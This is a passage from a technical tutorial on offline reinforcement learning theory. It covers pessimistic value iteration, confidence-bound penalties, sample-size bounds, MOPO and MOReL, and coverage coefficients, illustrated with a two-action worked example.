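A one-sided 95% bound for an action tried $n$ times has width $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$, which is 0.547 for the 5 tries of $b$ and 0.039 for the 1,000 tries of $a$. The success rate of $b$ could therefore be as low as $0.8-0.547=0.253$, which would make $b$ worth $9\times0.253\approx2.3$. Action $a$ led to the state with reward 0.6 every time, but its chance of doing so could be as low as $1-0.039=0.961$. If it led to the state with reward 0 the rest of the time, it would be worth $5.4\times0.961\approx5.2$.

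| Action | Tries | Best estimate | Lower bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1,000 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| $b$ | 5 | 7.2 | 2.3 | 3.6 |

The planner chooses $a$, so its gap relative to the comparator that picks $a$ is 0, compared with 1.8 for the planner that used its best estimates. The generic penalty from the formula above is slightly larger for $a$ because it allows for next states worth up to 10. It lowers the value of $a$ to 5.05 and leads to the same choice.

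With only five tries, this planner would not choose $b$ even if all five succeeded, because the lower bound would be $9\times(1-0.547)\approx4.1$, still below 5.2. If $b$'s true success rate were 80% and the observed rate matched it, the planner would need just over 30 tries before it preferred $b$.

### Why the gap is at most twice the penalty

Jin and colleagues prove the central result for a method they call pessimistic value iteration, which plans backwards through episodes of fixed length. The same argument works with discounting and covers VI-LCB. Write

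$$(\mathcal B V)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P^\star}V(s')$$

for the true backup of a function $V$, and $\hat{\mathcal B}V$ for the backup that uses the learned model. The penalty is valid if, with high probability,

$$\big|(\hat{\mathcal B}\hat V)(s,a)-(\mathcal B\hat V)(s,a)\big|\le\Gamma(s,a)\quad\text{for all }(s,a).$$

*Flow to Control* (2022) applies pessimistic value iteration to linear models. It calls a penalty with this property a $\xi$-uncertainty quantifier, where $\xi$ is the accepted chance of failure.

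Suppose the repetition has converged, and let $\iota(s,a)=(\mathcal B\hat V)(s,a)-\hat Q(s,a)$ be the amount by which $\hat Q$ falls short of the true backup. A valid penalty keeps this shortfall between 0 and $2\Gamma(s,a)$:

- It is at least 0 because $\hat Q(s,a)$ is either 0, which is no more than any true backup, or $(\hat{\mathcal B}\hat V)(s,a)-\Gamma(s,a)$, which is at most $(\mathcal B\hat V)(s,a)$.
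- It is at most $2\Gamma(s,a)$ because the algorithm subtracts $\Gamma$ once, and the estimation error can lower the result by up to another $\Gamma$.

Now compare $\hat V$ with the true value of any policy $\pi$. By the Bellman equation,

$$V^\pi(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V^\pi(s')-\hat V(s')\big]+\iota(s,\pi(s))-\big[\hat V(s)-\hat Q(s,\pi(s))\big].$$

Applying this equation again at $s'$, then at the state after it, and so on, gives a discounted sum over the path of $\pi$. From the start state,

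$$V^\pi-\hat V=\frac1{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\Big[\iota(s,a)-\big(\hat V(s)-\hat Q(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

For the learned policy, the term in round brackets is 0, because $\hat\pi$ takes the action with the highest $\hat Q$. Since $\iota\ge0$, its true value is at least $\hat V$. For the comparator, the term in round brackets is at least 0, so $V^{\pi^*}-\hat V$ is at most the average of $\iota$ along the comparator's path, divided by $1-\gamma$. Putting the two together,

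$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^*}}\big[\Gamma(s,a)\big].$$

The bound is twice the total discounted penalty the comparator would incur in the true environment. Like CPPO's bound, it depends only on the comparator's path. For the comparator that picks $a$, the generic Hoeffding penalty is 0.35 at the start and 0 afterwards, because the learner already knows what happens in the other states. The gap is therefore at most 0.70.

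Without a penalty, $\iota$ can be negative at the states and actions $\hat\pi$ visits, and this part of the gap is the spurious correlation described earlier. The remaining part is the average of $\iota$ along the comparator's trajectories. Jin and colleagues call it intrinsic uncertainty and prove that no algorithm can eliminate it.

The proof uses $\iota\ge0$ only on the learned policy's path and $\iota\le2\Gamma$ only on the comparator's. But the planner uses the penalty to choose the learned policy, so that policy's path is unknown until planning is finished. In practice, the designer must therefore establish that the penalty is valid everywhere the planner could send the policy.

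### From a penalty to a sample size

To turn the bound into a sample size, suppose there are $S$ states and $N$ independent records in total, and let $C$ be the largest ratio of the comparator's occupancy to the data's density at any state-action pair. A pair where the comparator has occupancy $d$ then has about $Nd/C$ records or more. Ignoring logarithms, its Hoeffding penalty is at most about $\frac1{1-\gamma}\sqrt{C/(Nd)}$ and contributes $\frac1{1-\gamma}\sqrt{Cd/N}$ to the average. A deterministic comparator uses one action per state, so there are at most $S$ such contributions, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality they sum to at most $\frac1{1-\gamma}\sqrt{SC/N}$. Hence

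$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\ \lesssim\ \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{SC}{N}},$$

and a gap of $g$ needs about $SC/((1-\gamma)^4g^2)$ records.

Hoeffding's inequality requires a function chosen before looking at the data, but this calculation applies it to $\hat V$, which the planner computes from the same records it uses to estimate $\hat P$. Rashidinejad and colleagues avoided the problem by using fresh records in each round of value iteration. There are about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, so each round gets only about a $1-\gamma$ fraction of the data, and the number of records required rises to $SC/((1-\gamma)^5g^2)$.

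**Penalties based on variance.** Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the next state's value. Bernstein's inequality also uses its variance, and gives a penalty of the form

$$\Gamma(s,a)\approx\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P(\cdot|s,a)}(\hat V)}{N(s,a)}}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)N(s,a)},$$

again up to constants and logarithms. The second term shrinks much faster than the first as records accumulate.

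The saving arises because the variance cannot be large at every step. A policy's total discounted reward lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so its variance is at most of order $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. That variance builds up over roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so the average step contributes only about $1/(1-\gamma)$. Hoeffding's inequality instead uses the worst case, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, at every step. In the two-action problem, choosing $b$ leads to a next state worth 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, a variance of 24. This choice makes up only 0.1 of the policy's occupancy and nothing random happens afterwards, so the average variance is 2.4, compared with the squared range of 100 that Hoeffding's inequality uses.

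With very few records, a variance-based penalty can be larger than a Hoeffding penalty. One standard form of Bernstein's inequality, which estimates the variance from the data, lowers the value of $a$ only from 5.4 to 5.35 because all 1,000 recorded outcomes of $a$ were the same. But $b$ was tried only five times, so the part of its penalty that doesn't depend on the variance is larger than the whole range of possible values. The lower bound for $b$ is therefore 0, and the planner still picks $a$.

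**Closing the gap to the lower bound.** *Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) removes both excess factors of $T$ for episodes of $T$ steps whose dynamics may differ from step to step. It first shows that VI-LCB with a Hoeffding penalty needs about $T^5SC/g^2$ episodes. A Bernstein penalty removes one factor of $T$. The other comes from splitting the data into $T$ parts to keep $\hat V$ independent of the records used at each step. To avoid most of this loss, the method learns a rough reference value function from a third of the data and estimates its expected next value from another third, which isn't split further. Only the difference between the current and reference values needs separate data for each step, and because this difference is small, splitting the data adds little error. The method needs about $T^3SC/g^2$ episodes if the target gap $g$ is small enough.

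The restriction to small $g$ matters when data are scarce. The strongest theorem that Chen and colleagues report, which they credit to Li and colleagues, removes it for discounted problems. It uses all the data in every round and handles the dependence with a leave-one-out argument, which compares $\hat V$ with a version that barely depends on the records of one pair. For $\gamma\ge1/2$ and any target $g$ up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, VI-LCB with a Bernstein penalty reaches a gap of at most $g$ to the optimal policy with high probability, once $N$ exceeds a constant times

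$$\frac{S\,C}{(1-\gamma)^3g^2}$$

and a logarithmic factor. The algorithm doesn't need to know $C$.

The table shows how much the powers of the horizon matter for $S=1{,}000$ and $C=10$, with constants and logarithms set to 1. The middle row comes from the simple calculation above, which assumes that the dependence between $\hat V$ and the data can be ignored.

| Penalty and use of the data | Power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ | $\gamma=0.9$, gap 1 out of 10 | $\gamma=0.99$, gap 10 out of 100 |
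|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, fresh records each round | 5 | $10^9$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Hoeffding, all records each round | 4 | $10^8$ | $10^{10}$ |
| Bernstein, all records each round | 3 | $10^7$ | $10^8$ |

Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order. If $N$ is below a small constant times $SC/((1-\gamma)^3g^2)$, then for every learning algorithm there is a problem on which it misses the target with probability at least 1/4. (The result assumes $\gamma\ge2/3$, more than 12 states, $C>2$ and a target gap that is small compared with $1/(1-\gamma)$.)

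The construction behind this bound gives nearly every state two actions that differ only in the probability of staying in that state, where the reward is 1 at each step. The two probabilities are close to $\gamma$ and differ by order $(1-\gamma)^2g$, just enough to change the value by order $g$. Telling the actions apart takes about $1/((1-\gamma)^3g^2)$ records from each state. Only about $1/(SC)$ of the records come from each of these states, so the total number of records needed matches the stated bound.

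CPPO's bound grows with the number of transition probabilities, roughly $S^2A$ for $S$ states and $A$ actions. VI-LCB needs an accurate estimate of only one number per state-action pair, the expected value of the next state under $\hat V$, so it can find a good policy with too few records to estimate the model. For a problem with no structure beyond its states and actions, VI-LCB's bound is smaller than CPPO's by a factor of about $SA/(1-\gamma)$ when the two coverage coefficients are equal.

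**Data from a near-expert.** A coverage coefficient $C$ close to 1 means that the data collector behaved almost like the comparator. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that when $C$ is below $1+1/N$, the gap of VI-LCB shrinks like $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$. In problems with one state, though, pessimism is not always the best use of such data. If more than half the records concern the best action, picking the most frequent action has an expected gap that falls exponentially with $N$, whereas the guarantee for the lower confidence bound falls only like $\sqrt{C/N}$. Picking the most frequent action would also have worked in the two-action problem. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the lower-confidence-bound rule cannot achieve the best rate for every $C$ unless it is given the range in which $C$ lies.

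### Linear models

Counting records doesn't help when the agent rarely sees the same state twice. Jin and colleagues extend the method to linear MDPs, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known $d$-dimensional feature vector $\phi(s,a)$. The true backup of any function $V$ is then linear in the features, so $(\mathcal BV)(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top w$ for some vector $w$.

Their setting has episodes of $T$ steps and no discounting. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it takes the recorded rewards plus the estimated values of the recorded next states as targets $y_i$, and fits them by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small pull towards zero:

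$$\Lambda=I+\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top,\qquad \hat w=\Lambda^{-1}\sum_i\phi_iy_i.$$

It then subtracts the penalty

$$\Gamma(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

keeps the result between 0 and the largest possible remaining reward, and acts greedily. People often call this an elliptical penalty, because the feature vectors with the same penalty form an ellipsoid. It is small in directions that the recorded features cover well and large in the others.

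The form of the penalty follows from the regression. Each target is $y_i=\phi_i^\top w+\eta_i$, where the noise $\eta_i$ has mean 0 for a fixed value function. Substituting this into the formula for $\hat w$ gives $\hat w-w=\Lambda^{-1}(\sum_i\phi_i\eta_i-w)$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$\big|\phi^\top(\hat w-w)\big|\le\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{z^\top\Lambda^{-1}z},\qquad z=\sum_i\phi_i\eta_i-w.$$

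The second factor doesn't depend on the pair being evaluated, so one constant $\beta$ can bound it for all pairs. Jin and colleagues show that a $\beta$ of order $dT$, times the square root of a logarithm, is enough. This also allows for the dependence between the estimated values and the data. The penalty is then valid and the previous proof applies, with sums over steps in place of discounted sums:

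$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\le2\beta\sum_{h=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Big[\sqrt{\phi(s_h,a_h)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s_h,a_h)}\Big],$$

where $\Lambda_h$ is the matrix for step $h$. The bound assumes nothing about coverage. If the data miss the comparator's path, the right side is simply large. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can improve on it by more than factors of $d$ and $T$.

The count-based penalty is a special case. If every pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for the rest, then $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi=1/(N(s,a)+1)$ and the penalty is $\beta/\sqrt{N(s,a)+1}$. For $b$ in the two-action problem, this is $0.41\beta$. If the features overlapped, say $\phi(a)=(1,0)$ and $\phi(b)=(0.8,0.6)$, the learner could also use the 1,000 records of $a$ to learn about $b$. The penalty for $b$ would fall only slightly, to $0.36\beta$, because only the five records of $b$ provide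 data on the second direction. The smaller penalty is valid only if the backup is linear in those features.

### MOPO and MOReL

The algorithms so far build their penalties from counts or known features. Two methods from 2020 allow the error estimate to come from any source, so the model can be a neural network. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues subtract a multiple of the estimated model error from the reward. In *MOReL*, Kidambi and colleagues end the simulation when the agent reaches a state-action pair where they don't trust the model. The original theorems hold under slightly more general conditions than the versions here, which use total variation distance, rewards between 0 and 1, and the same start state in the model and the real environment.

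**MOPO.** Suppose an error estimate $u(s,a)$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\hat P(\cdot|s,a),P^\star(\cdot|s,a)\big)\le u(s,a)\quad\text{for all }(s,a).$$

MOPO replaces the reward with $r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a)$, where $\lambda=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and finds the best policy in the learned model with this new reward. The theorem states that, for every comparator,

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\le\frac{2\lambda}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\hat d^{\pi^*}}\big[u(s,a)\big].$$

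Here $\hat d^{\pi^*}$ is the comparator's occupancy in the learned model. The proof applies the simulation lemma with the true and learned dynamics exchanged to show that the true value of any policy $\pi$ differs from its value in the learned model by at most $\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma}\mathbb E_{\hat d^\pi}[u]$. MOPO subtracts this same amount as its total penalty, so the penalised value is a lower bound on the true value and falls short of it by at most twice the total penalty. The proof is completed by splitting the gap into three terms, as in CPPO's proof.

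With the Hoeffding widths as error estimates $u$, MOPO assigns $b$ a value of $7.2-9\times0.547\approx2.3$ and $a$ a value of $5.4-9\times0.039\approx5.05$, the same as VI-LCB with its generic penalty. The true model error at $b$ is $0.8-0.4=0.4$, so setting $u=0.4$ there would lower $b$ to its true value of 3.6. If $u$ were below 0.2 at $b$ and 0 at $a$, MOPO would choose $b$.

MOPO's bound averages the penalty over the state-action pairs that the comparator visits in the learned model, which may differ from those it visits in the real environment. The bound can therefore be large even when the data cover the latter well. If the penalised values are cut off at 0 in every backup, as in VI-LCB, the earlier proof applies with $\Gamma=\lambda u$ and gives an average over the pairs visited in the real environment. Rashidinejad and colleagues remark that the analysis of MOPO does not specify how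 the gap depends on coverage.

**MOReL.** Kidambi and colleagues divide the state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. At a known pair, the total variation distance between the learned and true dynamics must be at most $\alpha$. The planner's model follows $\hat P$ at known pairs, but every unknown pair leads to a halting state, where the agent stays for ever and gets the lowest possible reward, here 0. If $\tau$ is the step at which the comparator first reaches an unknown pair in the real environment, the best policy in this model satisfies

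$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\le\frac{2\gamma\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\gamma^{\tau}\big],$$

with $\gamma^\tau=0$ if it never does so.

The proof uses an intermediate world with the true dynamics at known pairs and the halting rule at unknown ones. Halting can only lower a policy's value, because it replaces future rewards with zeros, and it lowers the comparator's value by at most $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\mathbb E[\gamma^\tau]$. The planner's model differs from the intermediate world only at known pairs, by at most $\alpha$ at each pair, so the simulation lemma limits the difference in any policy's value to $\gamma\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. This error can count twice, because it can raise the learned policy's estimated value and lower the comparator's.

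The second term is small if the comparator reaches unknown pairs only late. With $\gamma=0.9$, a comparator that first meets an unknown pair at step 20 adds $10\times0.9^{21}\approx1.1$ to the bound. The first term is less lenient because it counts the full $\alpha$ at every step. In the two-action problem with $\alpha=0.1$, the Hoeffding widths make $a$ known and $b$ unknown. MOReL assigns them values of 5.4 and 0 and correctly chooses $a$, but its theorem bounds the gap only by 18, even though no value exceeds 10. MOPO's bound with the same error estimates is 0.70, because it counts each pair's own estimated error.

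Both theorems assume a bound on the model's error at each state-action pair separately. MOPO requires this bound for every pair, including those with no records, where it may have to be 1, the largest possible distance. MOReL requires it only for the pairs it labels known. Counting gives such a bound when there are few states, and the ellipsoid gives one when the model is linear in known features. For a neural network, a small average error on held-out records is not enough, because the planner can choose actions that lead to the few pairs where the error is large. The experiments in MOPO and MOReL both take their error estimates from ensembles of networks, and the theorems cover the resulting agents only if those estimates bound the error.

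## Checking that the data cover a good policy

In every bound so far, how much worse the learned policy can be than a comparator depends on how well the data cover that comparator. The algorithms can run without a value for the coverage coefficient, but calculating a numerical bound requires one. Researchers use several coefficients, which differ in what they require of the data and in how much one must know about the environment to compute them.

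### From the strictest coefficient to more lenient ones

The density ratio $d^\pi(s,a)/\rho(s,a)$ divides a policy's share of time at a state-action pair by the data's share. The strictest coefficient is the largest ratio over all pairs and all policies:

$$C_{\text{all}}=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\rho(s,a)}.$$

Fitted Q-iteration needs this coefficient to be finite, but in some environments it is very large for every dataset. Jiang and Xie describe a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to its own final state. With two actions and 20 steps there are $2^{20}$ final states, so at least one of them appears in less than a millionth of the last step's records. The policy that heads for that state reaches it every time, so the ratio there is more than a million. In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), coverability is the smallest coefficient that any data distribution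 could achieve.

**One comparator.** Pessimistic methods need a bounded ratio only for the comparator:

$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\rho(s,a)}.$$

This is the $C$ in the bounds for VI-LCB. It is never below 1, because both sets of shares add up to one. Treat the two-action problem as a single choice at the start state. The comparator that picks $a$ then has a ratio of $1{,}005/1{,}000\approx1$, and the comparator that picks $b$ has a ratio of $1{,}005/5=201$. (The earlier figure of 20.1 for $b$ was smaller because the choice makes up only a tenth of the discounted occupancy.)

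The maximum can exaggerate the problem. If a comparator spends 1% of its time where the ratio is 1,000 and the rest where it is 1, then $C=1{,}000$, but the average ratio over the comparator's time is only 11. Jiang and Xie point out that this average can replace the maximum. For any error $e(s,a)$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb E_{d^{\pi^*}}[e]=\mathbb E_\rho\Big[\frac{d^{\pi^*}}{\rho}\,e\Big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_\rho\Big[\Big(\frac{d^{\pi^*}}{\rho}\Big)^2\Big]\,\mathbb E_\rho[e^2]},$$

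and the first factor under the root is the comparator's average ratio.

**Clipping.** With $S$ states, Chen and colleagues also give a clipped coefficient:

$$C_{\text{clip}}=\max_{s,a}\frac{\min\{d^{\pi^*}(s,a),\,1/S\}}{\rho(s,a)}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 states and four actions, the data are spread evenly over the 4,000 pairs, and the comparator spends nearly all its time at one pair. Then $C$ is nearly 4,000 and $C_{\text{clip}}$ is 4. The Hoeffding calculation for VI-LCB shows why many bounds stated with $C$ also hold with $C_{\text{clip}}$. Up to factors of the horizon, a pair with occupancy $d$ adds $d/\sqrt{N\rho}$ to the average penalty. If $d$ exceeds $1/S$, then $\rho$ is at least $1/(S\,C_{\text{clip}})$, so the pair adds at most $d\sqrt{S\,C_{\text{clip}}/N}$. Together, these pairs add at most $\sqrt{S\,C_{\text{clip}}/N}$, because their occupancies sum to at most 1. The remaining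 pairs together add at most the same amount, by the original argument.

**Known features.** If the effect of every action is linear in a known feature vector $\phi(s,a)$, the data need to cover only the directions in feature space that the comparator uses. The relative condition number measures this:

$$C_\phi=\sup_x\frac{\mathbb E_{d^{\pi^*}}\big[(x^\top\phi)^2\big]}{\mathbb E_\rho\big[(x^\top\phi)^2\big]}.$$

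The earlier example had overlapping features $\phi(a)=(1,0)$ and $\phi(b)=(0.8,0.6)$. If we add an action $c$ that never appears in the data, with $\phi(c)=(0.9,0.3)$, its density ratio is infinite. But $\phi(c)$ lies halfway between $\phi(a)$ and $\phi(b)$, so the learner can estimate the effect of $c$ by averaging its estimates for $a$ and $b$. This gives $C_\phi=\frac14(1.005+201)\approx50.5$ for $c$, while the coefficient for $b$ is still 201. Averaging helps only if the true effect of $c$ also lies halfway between those of $a$ and $b$.

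Uehara and Sun's coefficient $C_{\pi^*}$, from the theorem for CPPO, can be much smaller than $C$ only if the model class is restricted. If the class contains a model that is wrong at one state-action pair and right everywhere else, that model's error ratio equals the density ratio at that pair. A class with such a model for every pair therefore has $C_{\pi^*}=C$. This happens when the problem has no structure beyond its states and actions. A neural network that can change its prediction at one pair while barely changing the others comes close to this case. Enlarging the network makes the class more likely to contain the true model, but it can raise the coverage coefficient and never lower it.

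Uehara and Sun show that when the state is known to consist of separate factors, ratios for the individual factors can replace the ratio for the whole state. Suppose a state has ten sensor readings, each with ten possible values, and each reading evolves independently of the others. Ignoring actions, if the data are spread uniformly over all combinations of readings and the comparator stays at one combination, the ratio for the whole state is $10^{10}$, but the ratio for each reading is only 10.

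**The ordering.** For every non-negative function $g$ of the state-action pair,

$$\mathbb E_{d^{\pi^*}}[g]\le C\,\mathbb E_\rho[g].$$

Setting $g=(x^\top\phi)^2$ shows that $C_\phi\le C$, and setting $g$ to a model's squared total variation error shows that $C_{\pi^*}\le C$. The definitions alone give $C_{\text{clip}}\le C\le C_{\text{all}}$. The three lenient coefficients have no general order among themselves. For linear mixture models, whose transition probabilities are linear in known features, Uehara and Sun define a version of the condition number that never exceeds $C_{\pi^*}$. But their bound multiplies it by an extra factor of the feature dimension, so the smaller coefficient doesn't always give the better guarantee. Ni and colleagues define a Bayesian coefficient that is at most $C_{\pi^*}$, for guarantees that hold on average over a prior.

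### A covered policy need not be a good one

None of these coefficients includes the comparator's reward. In the two-action problem, the ratio for $a$ is about 1 whether $a$ is the better or the worse action. The theorems are therefore consistent with the pessimistic planner's loss of 1.8 when $b$'s true success rate is 0.8, because the bound relative to $b$ is too loose to rule it out.

After the roughly 31 tries of $b$ that would make the planner switch, the ratio for $b$ would be $1{,}031/31\approx33$, still far from 1. The ratio must be judged against the size of the dataset, since $N/C$ is the number of records at the comparator's choice. With a hundred times as many records in the original proportions, the ratio for $b$ would still be 201, but there would be 500 tries of $b$, which would be ample.

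Suppose instead that the data contain only $a$, and that $a$ leads to a state with reward 0.1. The comparator $a$ then has a ratio of exactly 1, and the theorem guarantees a value near 0.9, although the untried $b$ is worth 3.6. Similarly, if every patient in a hospital's records received the same poor treatment, the records cover that treatment perfectly. Good coverage also isn't evidence of safety, because the guarantee doesn't account for harm that the reward function leaves out.

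### Why density ratios break down for deep agents

Many deep agents choose from a continuous range of actions, and their actor often outputs a single action for each state. If the data collector added random noise to its actions, the probability that it recorded exactly that action is zero, so the density ratio is infinite.

Randomising the comparator can make the density ratio finite, but it may still be very large. Suppose that the state and action coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with the same centre in the data and under the comparator, and that the data have twice the comparator's spread. The data then surround the comparator on all sides, but the density ratio at the centre is 2 for each coordinate, and these ratios multiply. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot common in benchmarks, has 17 state and 6 action coordinates, so the largest ratio is $2^{23}$, or about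 8.4 million. Even the average ratio over the states and actions the comparator visits is about 13,000. If the comparator had the wider spread, the largest ratio would be infinite even with a single coordinate.

Counting works worse for camera images, because sensor noise means that practically no image occurs twice. Every recorded image then has a count of one and every new image a count of zero. A slight change in lighting can produce images that have zero probability under the data distribution, even though the robot's task is the same.

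The lenient coefficients can remain finite in such problems because they use structure that links one state to another. Computing them then requires knowledge of that structure:

| Coefficient | What the data must contain | What one must know to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| $C_{\text{all}}$ | Every pair that any policy reaches | The data density and every policy's occupancy |
| $C$ | Every pair that the comparator reaches | The data density and the comparator's occupancy |
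| $C_{\text{clip}}$ | The same pairs, but fewer records where the comparator spends most time | The same, plus the number of states |
| $C_\phi$ | Every feature direction that the comparator uses | The comparator's occupancy and the true features |
| $C_{\pi^*}$ | Pairs that reveal any model error that matters to the comparator | The comparator's occupancy and the true dynamics |

### What a practitioner can compute

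In a one-step problem with known features, the records are enough. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, bound the gap by

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\Big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbb E\big[\phi(s,\pi^*(s))\big]\Big\|_1,$$

where $k$ is the number of features, $\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the records, and the expectation is over a known distribution of states. Counting the eventual per-step reward as the outcome of the choice, with one feature per action and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.17 for the comparator $a$ and 2.4 for $b$. The reward cannot exceed 1, so the second figure is worthless, and the practitioner can see this without any further experiment.

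In problems with more than one step, the comparator's later states depend on the unknown dynamics. Jiang and Xie note that this rules out the otherwise natural algorithm of computing each policy's error bound from its own density ratio and subtracting it from the policy's estimated value. We can estimate the comparator's occupancy by simulating it in the learned model, but the model is least reliable where data are scarce. If the model wrongly predicts that the comparator will return to states that the data cover, the estimated coverage will be too high.

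Importance weighting doesn't require knowing the dynamics. For each recorded trajectory, it multiplies together the ratios of the comparator's action probabilities to the data collector's. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the collector chose between two actions at random, only about one 20-step trajectory in a million matches a deterministic comparator throughout. Jiang and Xie observe that this exponential growth occurs even in an environment with a single state, where the density ratio is only 2.

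A practitioner can bound the density ratio without a model in one case, when a fraction $f$ of the data comes from the comparator's own occupancy. Then $\rho\ge f\,d^{\pi^*}$ everywhere, so the ratio is at most $1/f$. For example, if half the data comes from an expert, the ratio for that expert is at most 2, even when the states are images. Logged steps usually have equal weight whether they come early or late, so they need discount weights to match the occupancy. The argument depends on knowing who collected the data, and it gives no bound for a new policy that combines parts of different trajectories.

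### Proxies for coverage

Steier recommends estimating density ratios or ridge leverage scores before trying to improve a policy. If coverage looks poor, he advises practitioners to report an interval for the policy's value and wait for more data before deploying the policy.

A common way to estimate a density ratio is to train a classifier to distinguish the comparator's state-action pairs from the recorded ones. This requires samples of the comparator's pairs, which again depend on the dynamics. The classifier also learns typical ratios more easily than the rare large ones that determine $C$. The ridge leverage score, $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$, is the quantity under the square root in the elliptical penalty. In a deep agent, the features come from a learned encoder, which may give an unfamiliar state almost the same features as a familiar one, and so almost the same score. Many agents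 use ensemble disagreement instead, but networks trained on the same records can all make the same wrong prediction.

Another proxy is state-action coverage (SACo), which *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines as the number of distinct state-action pairs in a dataset divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size. In 6,750 training runs on six environments, variants of the deep Q-network, a value-based method without pessimism, needed high SACo to find a good policy. Algorithms that keep the policy close to the data collector's also did well on data with high average reward. This fits the theory, in which methods without pessimism need data on many policies.

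But SACo ignores how often each pair occurs. A dataset with 1,000 tries of $a$ and 5 of $b$ contains two distinct pairs, and so does one with about 500 of each. SACo is a simplification of the dataset's entropy, which does distinguish the two datasets. Exponentiating the entropy gives an effective number of pairs, which is 1.03 for the first dataset and 2 for the second. Neither measure depends on a comparator, so both can be high when the data miss the one route a good policy would take.

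*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) measures both breadth and local density in datasets for a factory scheduling problem. The dataset with the greatest local density contained only about half as many distinct state-action pairs as the dataset from random decisions. Ranking the datasets by breadth would therefore have been misleading about how much evidence surrounds each pair.

Some scores measure quality instead of coverage. The Bellman-Wasserstein distance, from *Expert or not?* (2025), scores a dataset by how far the data collector's behaviour is from random actions. Random data would score lowest, even though they cover every action in a one-step problem. With more steps, random behaviour may cover little of what matters because, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) points out, it covers actions well only in the states it can reach.

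### Measurements on benchmark datasets

The most widely used benchmark, *D4RL* (Fu, 2020), includes data from hand-designed controllers, human demonstrators and mixtures of policies. Labels such as "random", "medium" and "expert" describe the policies that collected its robot datasets. The newer OGBench has "noisy" datasets for its manipulation tasks. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) describes these as covering more state-action pairs but containing worse behaviour.

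Two studies try to measure the coverage of D4RL by grouping similar records into clusters. *SAMG* (2024) pools the datasets of all quality levels for each of three simulated robots, then reduces the dimension of the states and actions and clusters them. It counts a cluster as covered by a dataset if more than 50 of that dataset's sampled records fall in it, and repeats the procedure on ten random samples, each a tenth of the data. The coverage rate is the proportion of clusters that a dataset covers, so states missing from all the pooled datasets cannot lower it.

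*Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) divides the expert and medium data for each of three robots into 100 clusters. Before clustering, it multiplies the action coordinates by a factor between 1.7 and 3.7 to balance them against the more numerous state coordinates. The expert data concentrate in a few dense clusters, while the medium data spread more widely, most clearly for HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. The medium data aren't better for every theorem, though, because if the comparator is the policy that collected the expert data, those data have a density ratio of about 1, however narrow they are.

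Neither study compares a dataset with a particular comparator. On a benchmark, researchers could do this by running the comparator in the simulator and dividing its share of time in each cluster by the data's share. The result could reveal poor coverage but not establish good coverage, because merging pairs into a cluster can only lower the largest ratio. If $a$ and $b$ fell into the same cluster, the ratio for the comparator $b$ would drop from 201 to 1, but the data would still contain only five tries of $b$.

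## Checking that the model class contains the true dynamics

Even data that cover the comparator perfectly do not help if no model in the class can describe the observed transitions. CPPO's theorem assumes that the true dynamics $P^\star$ belong to the class $\mathcal M$, and its bound has no error term for a class that only approximates them. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* calls this the universally adopted assumption behind model-based and value-based theory. A neural network with a fixed architecture will rarely satisfy it exactly, so a practitioner needs to know how much a small violation weakens the guarantee.

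### How the lower bound fails

CPPO's worst-case value is a lower bound on a policy's true value because the version space contains the true model. If every model in the class is wrong, all the models in the version space may give too high a value to the same policy. This can happen even when the class contains a very accurate model, because the version space keeps the models with the highest likelihood, which may not be the most accurate.

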